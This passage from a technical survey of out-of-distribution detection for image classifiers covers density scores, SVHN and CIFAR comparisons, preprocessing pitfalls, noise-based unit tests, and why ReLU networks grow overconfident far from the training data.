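Serrà and colleagues proposed that these densities mostly reflect image complexity. Across twelve datasets, the correlation between PNG file size and log density was −0.94 for Glow and −0.96 for PixelCNN++, another generative model. They also averaged uniform noise images over increasingly large blocks of pixels. The density rose as the images became simpler, even though they still depicted no objects.

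They then corrected the density score by subtracting the compressed size of the image:

corrected score = bits per dimension under the model − bits per dimension after compression

An image now looks suspicious if the model describes it poorly compared with a general-purpose compressor. With a compressor called FLIF, the AUROCs were:

| Model trained on CIFAR-10 | SVHN, before / after | CIFAR-100, before / after |
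|---|---|---|
| Glow | 0.083 / 0.950 | 0.582 / 0.736 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.083 / 0.929 | 0.526 / 0.535 |

The correction reversed the SVHN result for both models, but PixelCNN++ still performed close to chance on CIFAR-100. The SVHN result also depended on the compressor, and with PNG the AUROC was only 0.787.

The reversal still occurs in newer models. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a modern flow model on CIFAR-10, and its density had an AUROC of 0.105 on SVHN. Correcting for PNG size raised this to 0.782. But when the training data was CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the same correction lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 0.179 to 0.077. Complexity is therefore an important part of the explanation, but subtracting it doesn't always fix the problem.

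### Can a prototype score have the same problem?

A score that measures distance from the centre of a reference distribution can reverse in the same way if the training images lie away from that centre. A ZClassifier that met its training target would avoid this, because its training images would have almost the lowest possible score. However, Shim's logit-noise and covariance results suggest that the actual outputs were some distance from the prototypes, so unfamiliar images could be closer.

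Image complexity alone doesn't explain the reversed ranking that Shim found without the KL term. Generative models score SVHN and noise on opposite sides of CIFAR-10. Glow, for example, has an AUROC of 0.083 on SVHN and 1.000 on noise, while Shim's network had AUROCs close to 0 on both.

Measuring density on a classifier's features instead of on pixels can also avoid the reversal. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a generative model on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The generative model's density had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN and 0.865 on CIFAR-100.

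They also proved that low density is the best possible OOD score if OOD inputs are spread evenly over the space. SVHN's house numbers violate this assumption in pixel space, because they are concentrated where a CIFAR-10 model's density is high. Moving from pixels to features changes which regions are dense, so the same images may no longer be concentrated where density is high.

### SVHN beside CIFAR-100

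Zhang and colleagues class SVHN as far-OOD for CIFAR-10 because it differs in both content and low-level statistics, and they expect these differences to make it easier to detect. CIFAR-100 is near-OOD. Both CIFAR datasets come from a larger collection, Tiny Images, so contrast and smoothness do little to tell them apart.

The next table compares detectors on both datasets, using results from Järve and colleagues and from *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl et al., 2026). Every detector except file size uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10.

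| Detector | Source | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| File size, small files suspicious | Serrà and colleagues | 0.517 | 0.923 |
| ASH, which prunes features | Järve and colleagues | 0.741 | 0.735 |
| Maximum softmax probability (MSP) | Krumpl et al. | 0.872 | 0.913 |
| Largest logit | Järve and colleagues | 0.863 | 0.917 |
| Nearest neighbours | Järve and colleagues | 0.897 | 0.927 |
| ViM, which combines features and logits | Järve and colleagues | 0.878 | 0.945 |
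| PRISM, which uses several layers | Krumpl et al. | 0.884 | 0.958 |

SVHN is still useful for identifying a weak detector, such as ASH on this network, but less useful for ranking the better ones. ViM and PRISM beat the nearest-neighbour detector on SVHN but do worse than it on CIFAR-100. Using file size as the score beats both MSP and the largest logit on SVHN, so a result in that range isn't evidence that a detector does more than respond to smoothness.

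CIFAR-100 isn't a perfect test either. As Serrà and colleagues point out, it shares some kinds of animals and vehicles with CIFAR-10, so some of its images are not entirely OOD. Accepting one of those images may be reasonable.

KL Matching, which compares softmax outputs with an average template for each class, is also in the OpenOOD benchmark. Zhang and colleagues report these average AUROCs for near-OOD and far-OOD datasets:

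| Trained on | KL Matching, near / far | MSP, near / far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.792 / 0.827 | 0.880 / 0.907 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.766 / 0.762 | 0.803 / 0.778 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 0.808 / 0.885 | 0.833 / 0.901 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 0.766 / 0.876 | 0.760 / 0.852 |

KL Matching beats MSP only with 1,000 classes, the setting it was designed for. With ten classes, it may have a version of the problem that affects generative models. Suppose the template for "truck" is 0.95 truck and 0.05 automobile, because most trucks get a probability near 1 and a few doubtful ones lower the average. A truck with a probability of 1 has a divergence of 0.051 from this template. An unfamiliar image with 0.90 truck and 0.10 automobile has a divergence of only 0.021, so KL Matching rates it as more familiar than the typical truck, whereas MSP would rank the two images correctly.

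### When SVHN is not the easier test

Training on CIFAR-100 makes SVHN harder to detect. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) gives these AUROCs, with CIFAR-10 now serving as the near-OOD dataset:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| KL Matching | 0.739 | 0.793 |
| MSP | 0.785 | 0.784 |
| Largest logit | 0.792 | 0.817 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.770 | 0.842 |

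MSP detected the house numbers in SVHN no more easily than the photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Which dataset is easier to detect can also depend on the network. With one of the networks tested in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), KL Matching did better on CIFAR-10 (0.814) than on SVHN (0.791).

Detectors have more room to differ on SVHN in this setting. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports AUROCs on SVHN ranging from 0.784 for MSP to 0.922 for its proposed method.

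Detectors based on CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, have almost no room left to improve on SVHN. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.9997 on SVHN with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution (ID) dataset. With CIFAR-100 as ID, the same method reached 0.994 on SVHN but only 0.867 on Tiny ImageNet. CLIP's pretraining data probably included many digits, so it isn't fair to compare it with a network that has seen only CIFAR images. Still, these results show that SVHN is no longer useful for ranking the strongest detectors.

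*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) used four CLIP-based distances between datasets to sort OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. When the training data was CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, SVHN fell in the mid group, while textures and scenes were far. When it was Tiny ImageNet, SVHN was far. Whether SVHN counts as an easy test therefore depends on the training data and on how one measures similarity.

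### Near-perfect detection from preprocessing

Preparing two datasets differently can make detection trivial. Enlarging small images blurs them, and a detector can respond to the blur. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier test of CIFAR-10 against CelebA in which enlarging the smaller images gave an AUROC of 0.999, while shrinking the larger ones gave 0.502.

For a similar reason, Zhang and colleagues excluded resized versions of Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN, whose images contain obvious artefacts. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) still used the resized LSUN images as one of its far-OOD tests.

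SVHN and CIFAR-10 don't need resizing, but file compression could cause the same problem. Bomatter and colleagues' detector distinguished CIFAR-10 images from JPEG-compressed ones with an AUROC of 0.97, higher than its 0.946 on SVHN, even though compression didn't change what the pictures showed. If an experimenter saved only the OOD images as JPEGs, this detector could therefore do very well without responding to their content.

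Normalisation is another risk. Programs usually subtract the training set's average pixel value and divide by its standard deviation. The variances from Nalisnick and colleagues imply standard deviations of about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and 0.23 for SVHN, on a scale from 0 to 1. After correct normalisation, CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 1 and SVHN about 0.9. If the program doesn't normalise SVHN, its standard deviation stays at 0.23, and the network receives the images with a quarter of their proper contrast.

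Normalising SVHN with its own statistics is a subtler mistake. This removes a real difference between the datasets, and a deployed detector couldn't do the same because it wouldn't know which dataset an image came from.

Besides sending ID images through the code for OOD images, an experimenter can run these checks:

- Print the mean, standard deviation and range of each colour channel after preprocessing. For SVHN, a standard deviation near 0.23 suggests missing normalisation, and one of exactly 1 suggests normalisation with its own statistics.
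- Score the images in mixed batches as well as separate ones. If batch normalisation is still in training mode, an image's score will depend on the others in its batch.
- Report the AUROC of file size and contrast next to that of the detector.

### How much weight can an SVHN result bear?

If these checks reveal no problem, a high AUROC on SVHN is good evidence that the detector can flag house numbers with that classifier. It is much weaker evidence that the detector can flag other unfamiliar images. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, the detector that reached 0.946 on SVHN reached only 0.671 on CelebA. PRISM's advantage over MSP was 0.045 on SVHN but 0.012 on CIFAR-100.

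A high AUROC also doesn't show that the detector responds to the digits. A stricter test would pair each SVHN image with a CIFAR-10 image of similar file size, contrast and average colour, then compute the AUROC on those pairs alone. If ZClassifier's AUROC fell sharply from 0.9994, that would mean the original result depended heavily on these simple cues, whereas a score that stayed high would rule them out as the main explanation.

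## What happens when detectors are tested on Gaussian and uniform noise?

In published tests, some standard scores accepted nearly every noise image, while other scores computed on the same network rejected them all. Noise ought to be the easiest out-of-distribution (OOD) test. Unlike a photo of a house number, a noise image depicts nothing, so it clearly belongs to no known class.

### Two recipes and many variants

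For uniform noise, a program draws a random value between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness) for each colour channel of each pixel. For Gaussian noise, it draws the values from a bell curve. A common recipe uses a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, then clips the values, so negative ones become 0 and those above 1 become 1.

Clipping sets about 62% of the values in this noise to exactly 0 or 1. These limits are only half a standard deviation from the mean, so about 31% of the values fall below 0 and another 31% above 1. All three channels are clipped in nearly a quarter of the pixels, which makes those pixels pure black, white, red, green, blue, cyan, magenta or yellow.

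The clipped values are all 0.5 away from the mean, so they contribute 0.617 × 0.25 = 0.154 to the variance. The remaining 38% contribute 0.031. The total is 0.185, which gives a standard deviation of 0.43. The next table compares this with other recipes and with CIFAR-10 photographs, whose standard deviation is about 0.25:

| Recipe | Values at exactly 0 or 1 | Standard deviation | Contrast relative to CIFAR-10 |
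|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.05, clipped | 0% | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Uniform | 0% | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 0.5, clipped | 32% | 0.36 | 1.4 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1, clipped | 62% | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| Rademacher (each value 0 or 1 at random) | 100% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1, not clipped | 0% | 1.00 | 4.0 |

Four of these rows could be called "Gaussian noise" in a paper, even though their contrasts differ by a factor of 20. Results under the same name are comparable only if the settings match.

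Image size also affects the contrast of the noise that reaches the classifier. A classifier for large photographs usually shrinks its input first, which averages neighbouring pixels. Halving the width and height averages about four pixels into one, which halves the contrast of the noise. Noise generated directly at 32 by 32 pixels for a CIFAR-10 classifier keeps its full contrast because it isn't shrunk.

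Noise images drawn from the same distribution are also much more alike than photographs. In a 32 by 32 uniform noise image, each channel's average brightness is almost always within 0.02 of 0.5. A network may therefore give all of them nearly the same score, which can make the usual statistics misleading.

### An AUROC of 0.89 with almost nothing caught

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested two scores, maximum softmax probability (MSP) and ODIN, on Gaussian and uniform noise. ODIN changes the pixels slightly to raise the top probability, then computes MSP on the altered image, usually after dividing the logits by a large temperature.

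| Score | Noise | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Uniform | 0.891 | 99.6% |
| MSP | Gaussian | 0.881 | 99.8% |
| ODIN | Uniform | 0.901 | 99.1% |
| ODIN | Gaussian | 0.892 | 99.6% |

At the usual threshold, detectors using either score accepted more than 99% of the noise as in-distribution, even though an AUROC near 0.9 seems good.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still accept every noise image if the noise images have nearly identical scores. Suppose every noise image gets the same maximum softmax probability (MSP), and 11% of in-distribution (ID) images score lower. A random ID image then scores higher than a noise image 89% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.89. But the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is at their 5th percentile, and the noise images all score above it, so the detector accepts them all.

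| Percentile of the noise score among ID scores | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0.96 | 0% |
| 6th | 0.94 | 100% |
| 11th | 0.89 | 100% |
| 47th | 0.53 | 100% |

If the threshold rejects 5% of ordinary images, moving the noise scores from the 6th percentile of ordinary scores to the 4th takes the detector from catching none of the noise to catching all of it, while the AUROC hardly changes. A detector can therefore have an AUROC just under 0.95 and catch no noise. To catch noise at the 11th percentile, the user would have to reject more than 11% of ordinary images.

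More varied OOD images don't behave this way. When Liu and colleagues tested MSP on SVHN, its AUROC was similar (0.919), but its FPR@95 was only 48%.

Fan and colleagues clipped their Gaussian noise to the range from 0 to 1 but don't give its standard deviation or the classifier's training set. They left ODIN's temperature at 1 in their CIFAR experiments. If they did the same in the noise tests, ODIN differed from MSP only in the small change to the pixels and may have lacked its usual advantage.

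Adding a step that uses the network's features made the noise detectable. This step fits a linear regression to predict all the test images' scores from their features, then replaces each score with its prediction. With these predicted scores, MSP accepted only 0.01% of each kind of noise, while ODIN accepted 7% of the uniform noise and 15% of the Gaussian noise. The features evidently distinguished noise from photographs, even though MSP alone did not. But the regression is fitted to all the test images, including the noise, so the result doesn't show that the method would detect a single noise image among photographs.

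### All of the uniform noise and none of the Gaussian

A detector that rejects one kind of noise can accept the other. Berglind, Das and colleagues (2022), in *XOOD*, tested several scores on four ResNets trained on ImageNet. ReAct, one of these scores, caps unusually large features before computing the energy score. The table gives the FPR@95 of each score:

| Network | Noise | MSP | Energy | ReAct |
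|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Uniform | 97.5% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Gaussian | 100% | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| ResNet-34 | Uniform | 13.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-34 | Gaussian | 51.4% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | Uniform | 96.4% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-101 | Uniform | 72.9% | 3.3% | 0% |
| ResNet-101 | Gaussian | 100% | 100% | 0% |

On ResNet-50, the energy score rejected all the uniform noise but accepted all the Gaussian noise. Someone who tested only uniform noise would have concluded that energy fixes MSP's problem. On ResNet-34, the energy score does better than MSP on uniform noise but worse on Gaussian noise.

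The results show no simple trend with depth, and uniform noise is sometimes harder to detect than Gaussian noise. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, MSP accepted 27.3% of the uniform noise and 9.2% of the Gaussian noise, while energy accepted 18.0% and 1.2%, respectively.

An AUROC near 0.5 doesn't prove that two groups have the same distribution of scores. For ResNet-50, MSP's AUROC on Gaussian noise was only 0.532, but Berglind and colleagues also report 69.7% accuracy at the best possible threshold, with ID and noise images counted equally. Random scores would give about 50%. The noise scores were probably bunched near the middle of the ID range, as in the last row of the percentile table above.

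Berglind and colleagues' two detectors, XOOD-M and XOOD-L, rejected every noise image on all these networks. Both use the largest and smallest values that enter each activation layer (a layer that applies a simple nonlinear function to its inputs). XOOD-M measures the Mahalanobis distance of these values from those for training images, whereas XOOD-L applies logistic regression to them.

XOOD-L's result is less surprising than XOOD-M's, because XOOD-L's training included photographs with added Gaussian noise. The noise had a variance of up to 2, enough to obscure most of the picture. XOOD-M had no such training, so its success is better evidence that extreme values inside the network can reveal noise.

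### Photographs that were not OOD after all

The main advantage of noise over photographs is that its label is certain. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein checked whether the photographs in common OOD test sets for ImageNet really lacked ImageNet objects. They looked at 400 random images from each set and ignored the unclear ones:

| OOD test set | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
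| Species | 57.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes the classes overlap. For example, Places has a class for hayfields, and ImageNet has one for hay. In other cases the picture contains a familiar object, such as a plane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra among the "striped" textures.

A detector loses points on a test set like this when it correctly accepts an image containing an ImageNet object. Even a perfect detector, set to accept 95% of images with ImageNet objects, would have an FPR@95 of about 57% on Places. Bitterwolf and colleagues also show how a stronger network can score worse than a weaker one. A vision transformer confidently recognised a pole, an ImageNet class, in a photograph of an empty desert road. A ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so it got credit for rejecting the image.

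Cleaning the test sets lowered the FPR@95 of both MSP and the Mahalanobis distance, in some cases by more than half, and the Mahalanobis distance improved more. Mislabeled images also affect some of the earlier comparisons. For example, the Distance Aware Bottleneck's AUROC of 0.743 on ImageNet-O was computed with all 2,000 images labeled OOD, although about a fifth probably show an ImageNet object.

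Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to replace these sets. It has 5,879 photographs in 64 classes, and they inspected every photograph themselves. They also provide artificial images that any good detector should reject.

### Seventeen unit tests

Programmers use "unit test" for a small check that working software should always pass. The 17 OOD unit tests apply the same idea to detectors:

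- **Unsmoothed noise:** uniform, Gaussian and Rademacher noise, and ImageNet photographs with their pixels shuffled
- **Smoothed noise:** five kinds, including soft blotches of colour and sharper blobs
- **Flat images:** black, white, a random grey, or a random colour
- **Stripes:** three broad bands or many narrow ones, in four versions

Each test has 400 images, and a detector fails if it accepts more than 10% of them at the usual 95% threshold. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend reporting the number of failures, since an average could hide a complete failure on one test. All-black and all-white images are also a realistic danger, because a broken or covered camera can produce them.

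The black images are a real instance of the single-score example. They differ only in size and file format, so a detector should give them nearly the same score. On the five pretrained convolutional networks in the study, every detector accepted either 0% or 100% of them.

Rademacher noise gave some of the clearest contrasts between scores. ViM, one of the scores in the next table, adds a logit that is large when an image's features point in directions that are rare among the training features. "Pretrained" means the network was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about 21,000 classes.

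| Network | MSP | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT), pretrained | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 0% | 42.5% | 41.2% |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained | 0% | 100% | 100% |

With the ConvNeXt without pretraining, MSP rejected every noise image, while the Mahalanobis distance accepted them all. With ResNet, by contrast, MSP was usually the weakest score on noise.

The Mahalanobis distance, the relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM each failed several unit tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. The relative version takes the Mahalanobis distance and subtracts the image's distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. It was among the most reliable scores on the NINCO photographs, where it improved on MSP for most networks. A score can therefore do well on photographs and still fail on noise or blank images.

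A score based on angles did much better, failing several tests on only 7 of the 26 networks. It uses the cosine of the angle between an image's features and each class average, so the length of the feature vector has no effect.

### KL Matching copies MSP's mistakes

KL Matching, with its average template for each class, is the closest of these scores to one based on class prototypes. Bitterwolf and colleagues computed its templates from training images, so that it had no more data than the other scores. These are the shares of images accepted by MSP, KL Matching and the Mahalanobis distance, in that order:

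| Network | Gaussian | Rademacher | Shuffled photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-m, pretrained | 48.2 / 51.5 / 0% | 51.7 / 51.7 / 0% | 81.0 / 72.5 / 0% |
| ConvNeXt-T, pretrained | 3.2 / 8.5 / 4.0% | 1.2 / 2.2 / 11.5% | 16.0 / 27.0 / 0% |
| EfficientNetV2-M, pretrained | 0.2 / 0.8 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 14.2 / 14.5 / 0% |
| ViT-B | 0 / 0 / 19.0% | 0 / 0 / 0.5% | 43.8 / 44.8 / 22.8% |
| Swin V2-B | 0 / 0 / 51.2% | 0 / 0 / 49.5% | 25.0 / 24.5 / 3.0% |
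| DeiT3-B | 0 / 0.2 / 99.2% | 0 / 0 / 99.8% | 10.8 / 13.2 / 6.8% |

KL Matching and MSP usually accept similar shares of noise images, presumably because both use only the softmax probabilities. If the network gives a noise image the same probabilities as a typical photograph, neither score can distinguish the two, whatever template KL Matching uses. On BiT-m, a large ResNet, both scores accepted about half of the Gaussian and Rademacher noise. The Mahalanobis distance accepted none of it, but performed poorly on Swin and DeiT, where the two softmax scores made almost no errors.

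Shuffling a photograph's pixels into random positions destroys every object but keeps all the colours. Across five pretrained convolutional networks and four transformers without pretraining, KL Matching passed the Gaussian and Rademacher noise tests on eight of the nine models but failed the shuffled-photograph test on eight. So passing the traditional noise tests didn't mean it could recognise that an image contained no object, even when the pixels looked random.

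With 400 images, a rate near 10% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so MSP's 10.8% with DeiT is too close to the pass mark to be a clear failure.

KL Matching failed other simple tests. It accepted 70.5% of the images with horizontal stripes when used with a smaller-input DeiT3 and 29.2% with the pretrained ConvNeXt-B. On the NINCO photographs, it was about as good as MSP for the pretrained ViT, with an average FPR@95 of 50.3% compared with 51.9% for MSP.

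### Lowering the contrast

The Gaussian noise in the unit tests is much weaker than the commonly used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. For each image, the program picks one of seven standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.5. After clipping, six of the seven give less contrast than uniform noise. Rademacher noise has the highest contrast possible for pixel values between 0 and 1.

Two networks fail at opposite ends of this range of contrast. With the pretrained ConvNeXt-B, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 0.8% of the Gaussian noise and 42.5% of the Rademacher noise. With an EfficientNet-B7 pretrained on another large collection, it accepted 36.5% of the Gaussian noise and 1.0% of the Rademacher noise. Contrast is an obvious candidate for the cause, but the two kinds of noise also differ in that Rademacher noise has no intermediate values.

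A single rate for all seven contrasts also doesn't show how acceptance varied among them. With an overall rate of 36.5%, the EfficientNet detector may have accepted about a third of the images at every contrast, or nearly all images at two or three contrasts and almost none at the others. Separate results for each contrast would show which happened.

For generative models, it is possible to calculate how weak noise must be before it can pass as a photograph. A model's density can be expressed as a cost in bits, and no model can describe random data in fewer bits on average than the data's entropy. Pixel brightness comes in 256 levels. For Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of *s* levels, the entropy is approximately

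log₂(4.13 × s) bits per value

Glow needs an average of 3.464 bits per value to encode CIFAR-10 test photographs. Gaussian noise has the same entropy per value when its standard deviation *s* is about 2.7 levels, or about 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1. If clipping is negligible, Glow must therefore need more bits on average for any stronger Gaussian noise than for a photograph. Uniform noise requires at least 8 bits per value on average. This explains why Glow detected noise perfectly even though it rated SVHN images as more likely than CIFAR-10 images.

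Below a contrast of 0.01, noise is close to plain grey, and Glow assigns plain images a very high density. A density score that detects ordinary noise perfectly could therefore fail on very faint noise. Classifier scores could also fail, and at any contrast, because a network can map even the most complicated image to the same logits as a photograph.

### What does a pass prove?

If a detector rejects all 400 test images made with one noise recipe, it very likely accepts fewer than 0.75% of all images made that way. This result applies only to the network, score and recipe tested. The energy score's results on ResNet-50 show that a result for one recipe may imply little about another, even if the two kinds of noise look almost the same to a person.

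A detector that rejects noise images can still accept out-of-distribution photographs. With the pretrained ViT, the Mahalanobis distance had the best average result on NINCO and accepted none of the Rademacher, black or white images. But it accepted 84% of the donut images, which the network often classified as bagels, and 98% of the Galápagos fur seal images, which the network classified as sea lions.

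Detectors can rank in the opposite order on noise and on photographs. On ResNet-50, XOOD-M rejected all the Gaussian noise and ReAct rejected none. On scene photographs from Places, ReAct rejected 66.6% and XOOD-M 32.0%. Some of those scenes probably contained ImageNet objects, but this contamination affected both detectors.

Failing a noise test is more informative than passing one, because it shows that the detector can accept even a simple image with no content. Every standard score failed on at least one network. MSP failed on plain noise with several ResNets, both MSP and KL Matching failed on BiT-m, and the Mahalanobis distance failed with most of the newer architectures unless they had suitable pretraining.

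Shim's nearly perfect results for the ResNet version of ZClassifier therefore rule out one serious defect, at least for the noise settings used, which the paper does not report. Shuffling the pixels of CIFAR-10 test photographs would be a harder test. Each shuffled image would have the same average colour and contrast as the original, so the detector could not score well just because of a difference in brightness or a mistake in normalisation.

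## Why can a network treat noise as a familiar class, and what prevents it?

A classifier can treat a noise image as familiar for several unrelated reasons. Its confidence can grow with distance from the training data, and its layers can average, discard or rescale whatever made the image unusual. Fixing one of these problems often does not fix the others.

### Confidence far from the training data

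Most convolutional classifiers use ReLU activations, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with 0. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that multiplying an input by a large enough number drives such a network's softmax confidence towards 1, for almost every input. The proof has three steps:

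1. Each ReLU is either on or off. For any fixed on-off pattern, the network is just a linear function plus a constant. The patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions.
2. Multiply an image *x* by a growing factor α, which moves it along a straight line. The line can't return to a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region.
3. In that region, the logit of class *k* is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k and a_k are constants. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of the others by an amount proportional to α, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

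When the logits of two classes differ by 0.5α − 1, the confidence is 98.2% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20.

The theorem covers networks with fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, including those with max or average pooling. It requires that no two classes have identical slopes in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network. It doesn't cover networks that divide each image's features by their own spread just before the output, as many transformers do, because the division cancels the scaling.

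The theorem also needs unlimited inputs, whereas pixel values stop at 1. It therefore doesn't explain high confidence on ordinary noise images. Hein and colleagues tested how far the effect reaches by scaling up uniform noise until the network was 99.9% confident, then projecting the pixel values back into the range from 0 to 1:

| Trained on | Median scaling factor needed | Still above 95% confidence after projection |
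|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

Valid images can thus produce very high confidence, but these images are no longer ordinary noise. At a factor of 8.1, about 88% of the values exceed 1, so the projected image is mostly white with scattered darker specks.

The growth that makes softmax confidence unreliable should help the prototype KL score. If one mean grows by 0.5 for each unit of α and the others stay at 0, it reaches 10 at α = 20. The softmax probability is then 99.96%, but the mean part of the score is ½ × 9² = 40.5. The log-variances also change in proportion to α, and the score rises whether they increase or decrease. So when α is large enough, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) rates the input as very familiar, while the KL score rates it as very unfamiliar.

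### Keeping confidence low far away

Temperature scaling divides all logits by a constant *T*. It adds almost no computation, but the gap between the logits still grows without limit as the input gets larger, so an input about *T* times larger reaches the same confidence.

A Bayesian last layer does impose a limit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replaced the last layer's fixed weights with a Gaussian distribution that has mean μ and covariance Σ. For two classes and features φ, the logit becomes approximately

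μ · φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

Larger features increase both the numerator and the denominator, so the logit levels off. With a single feature and μ = 2, the confidence is:

| Variance of the weight | Feature = 1 | Feature = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary network) | 88% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 78% | 83% | 83% |

A larger variance lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on familiar images. The method can use an already trained network and doesn't change its predicted classes. Kristiadi and colleagues proved the limit only for two classes but report good results with more.

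The term φᵀΣφ is close to what Shim wanted from ZClassifier's variances. It can become large when an image's features point in a direction that the training data left uncertain, whereas ZClassifier's loss trains every variance towards 1. But φᵀΣφ can't separate a noise image from a photograph with the same features.

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, obtained a guarantee for any number of classes by adding two density models to the classifier. One describes in-distribution (ID) images and the other describes out-of-distribution (OOD) images. With *M* classes and equal prior weights, the final probability is

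[ p_in(x) × softmax probability + p_out(x) × 1/M ] / [ p_in(x) + p_out(x) ]

The in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) densities are each a mixture of 100 Gaussians over the pixels, and the OOD Gaussians are at least twice as wide as the ID ones. Far from the data, the ID density falls off faster, so the OOD density p_out dominates and each of the M classes gets a probability close to 1/M.

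With this many pixels, "far" can mean well beyond the typical ID samples. If the ID and OOD distributions are Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions with the same centre and standard deviations of σ and 2σ respectively, typical ID samples lie about 55σ from the centre, but p_out overtakes p_in only at about 75σ. With ten classes, the highest possible confidence then drops abruptly, from 55% at 75.35σ to 11% at 75.43σ.

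### Averaging and pooling

The average of an 8-by-8 patch of uniform noise varies much less than the individual pixels do. Each pixel has a standard deviation of 0.289, while the average of 64 independent pixels has a standard deviation of 0.289/8 = 0.036. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are similar, so averaging preserves much more of the contrast. A layer that only averages would therefore turn noise into nearly flat grey.

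Other filters respond strongly to noise. For example, the output of a filter that subtracts a pixel from its neighbour has a standard deviation of 0.41 on uniform noise, but would have one of only 0.08 on photographs with a contrast of 0.25 and a correlation of 0.95 between neighbours. After a ReLU, the response to noise averages 1/6, and the average over the 512 separate pixel pairs in a 32-by-32 image varies by only about 0.01 between images. Different noise images therefore tend to give the later layers similar inputs, though not necessarily the inputs a grey image would give.

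Max pooling passes on only the largest value in each patch, which pushes noise toward the top of its range. The largest of four values drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 averages 0.8, and the largest of 64 averages 0.985. VGG-11 uses max pooling repeatedly, while ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole image at the end, so the same noise can reach their output layers in quite different forms.

In *Supervised Contrastive Prototype Learning*, Fostiropoulos and Itti (2022) found that a pretrained ResNet put 99% of uniform noise images in a single class, with high probability. They attribute this to the network choosing its most difficult class, the one with the least distinctive features. In *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022) similarly found that OOD images tend to fall into classes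 whose features are distributed like those of the whole training set. Both accounts concern which class the images fall into. Averaging could explain why nearly all the noise images fall into the same one, because it makes them almost identical.

Smoothed noise can also pass as a familiar class, so averaging isn't the full explanation. Hein and colleagues blurred noise with a Gaussian filter and restored its full range, which produced blotches large enough to survive averaging over small patches. Their CIFAR-10 network averaged 82.5% confidence on these images, compared with 94.9% on test photographs, and MSP accepted 81.8% of the noise images at the usual threshold.

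### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, the early layers map a noise image to the same features as a truck image. Everything computed from those features is then the same for both images, including the KL score, so no choice of temperature, threshold or prototype can separate them.

Ordinary training does little to stop a network from treating noise as a familiar class because, as Keshtmand and colleagues point out, cross-entropy does not push the network to learn more than the minimum needed to tell its classes apart.

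One repair requires the features to preserve distances between images. Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, write the condition as

L₁ × input distance ≤ feature distance ≤ L₂ × input distance

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features. A gradient penalty can encourage both during training, but it takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating through the network's input gradients. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, takes less computation but needs residual layers to preserve distances, so it would suit ResNet-18 but not VGG-11.

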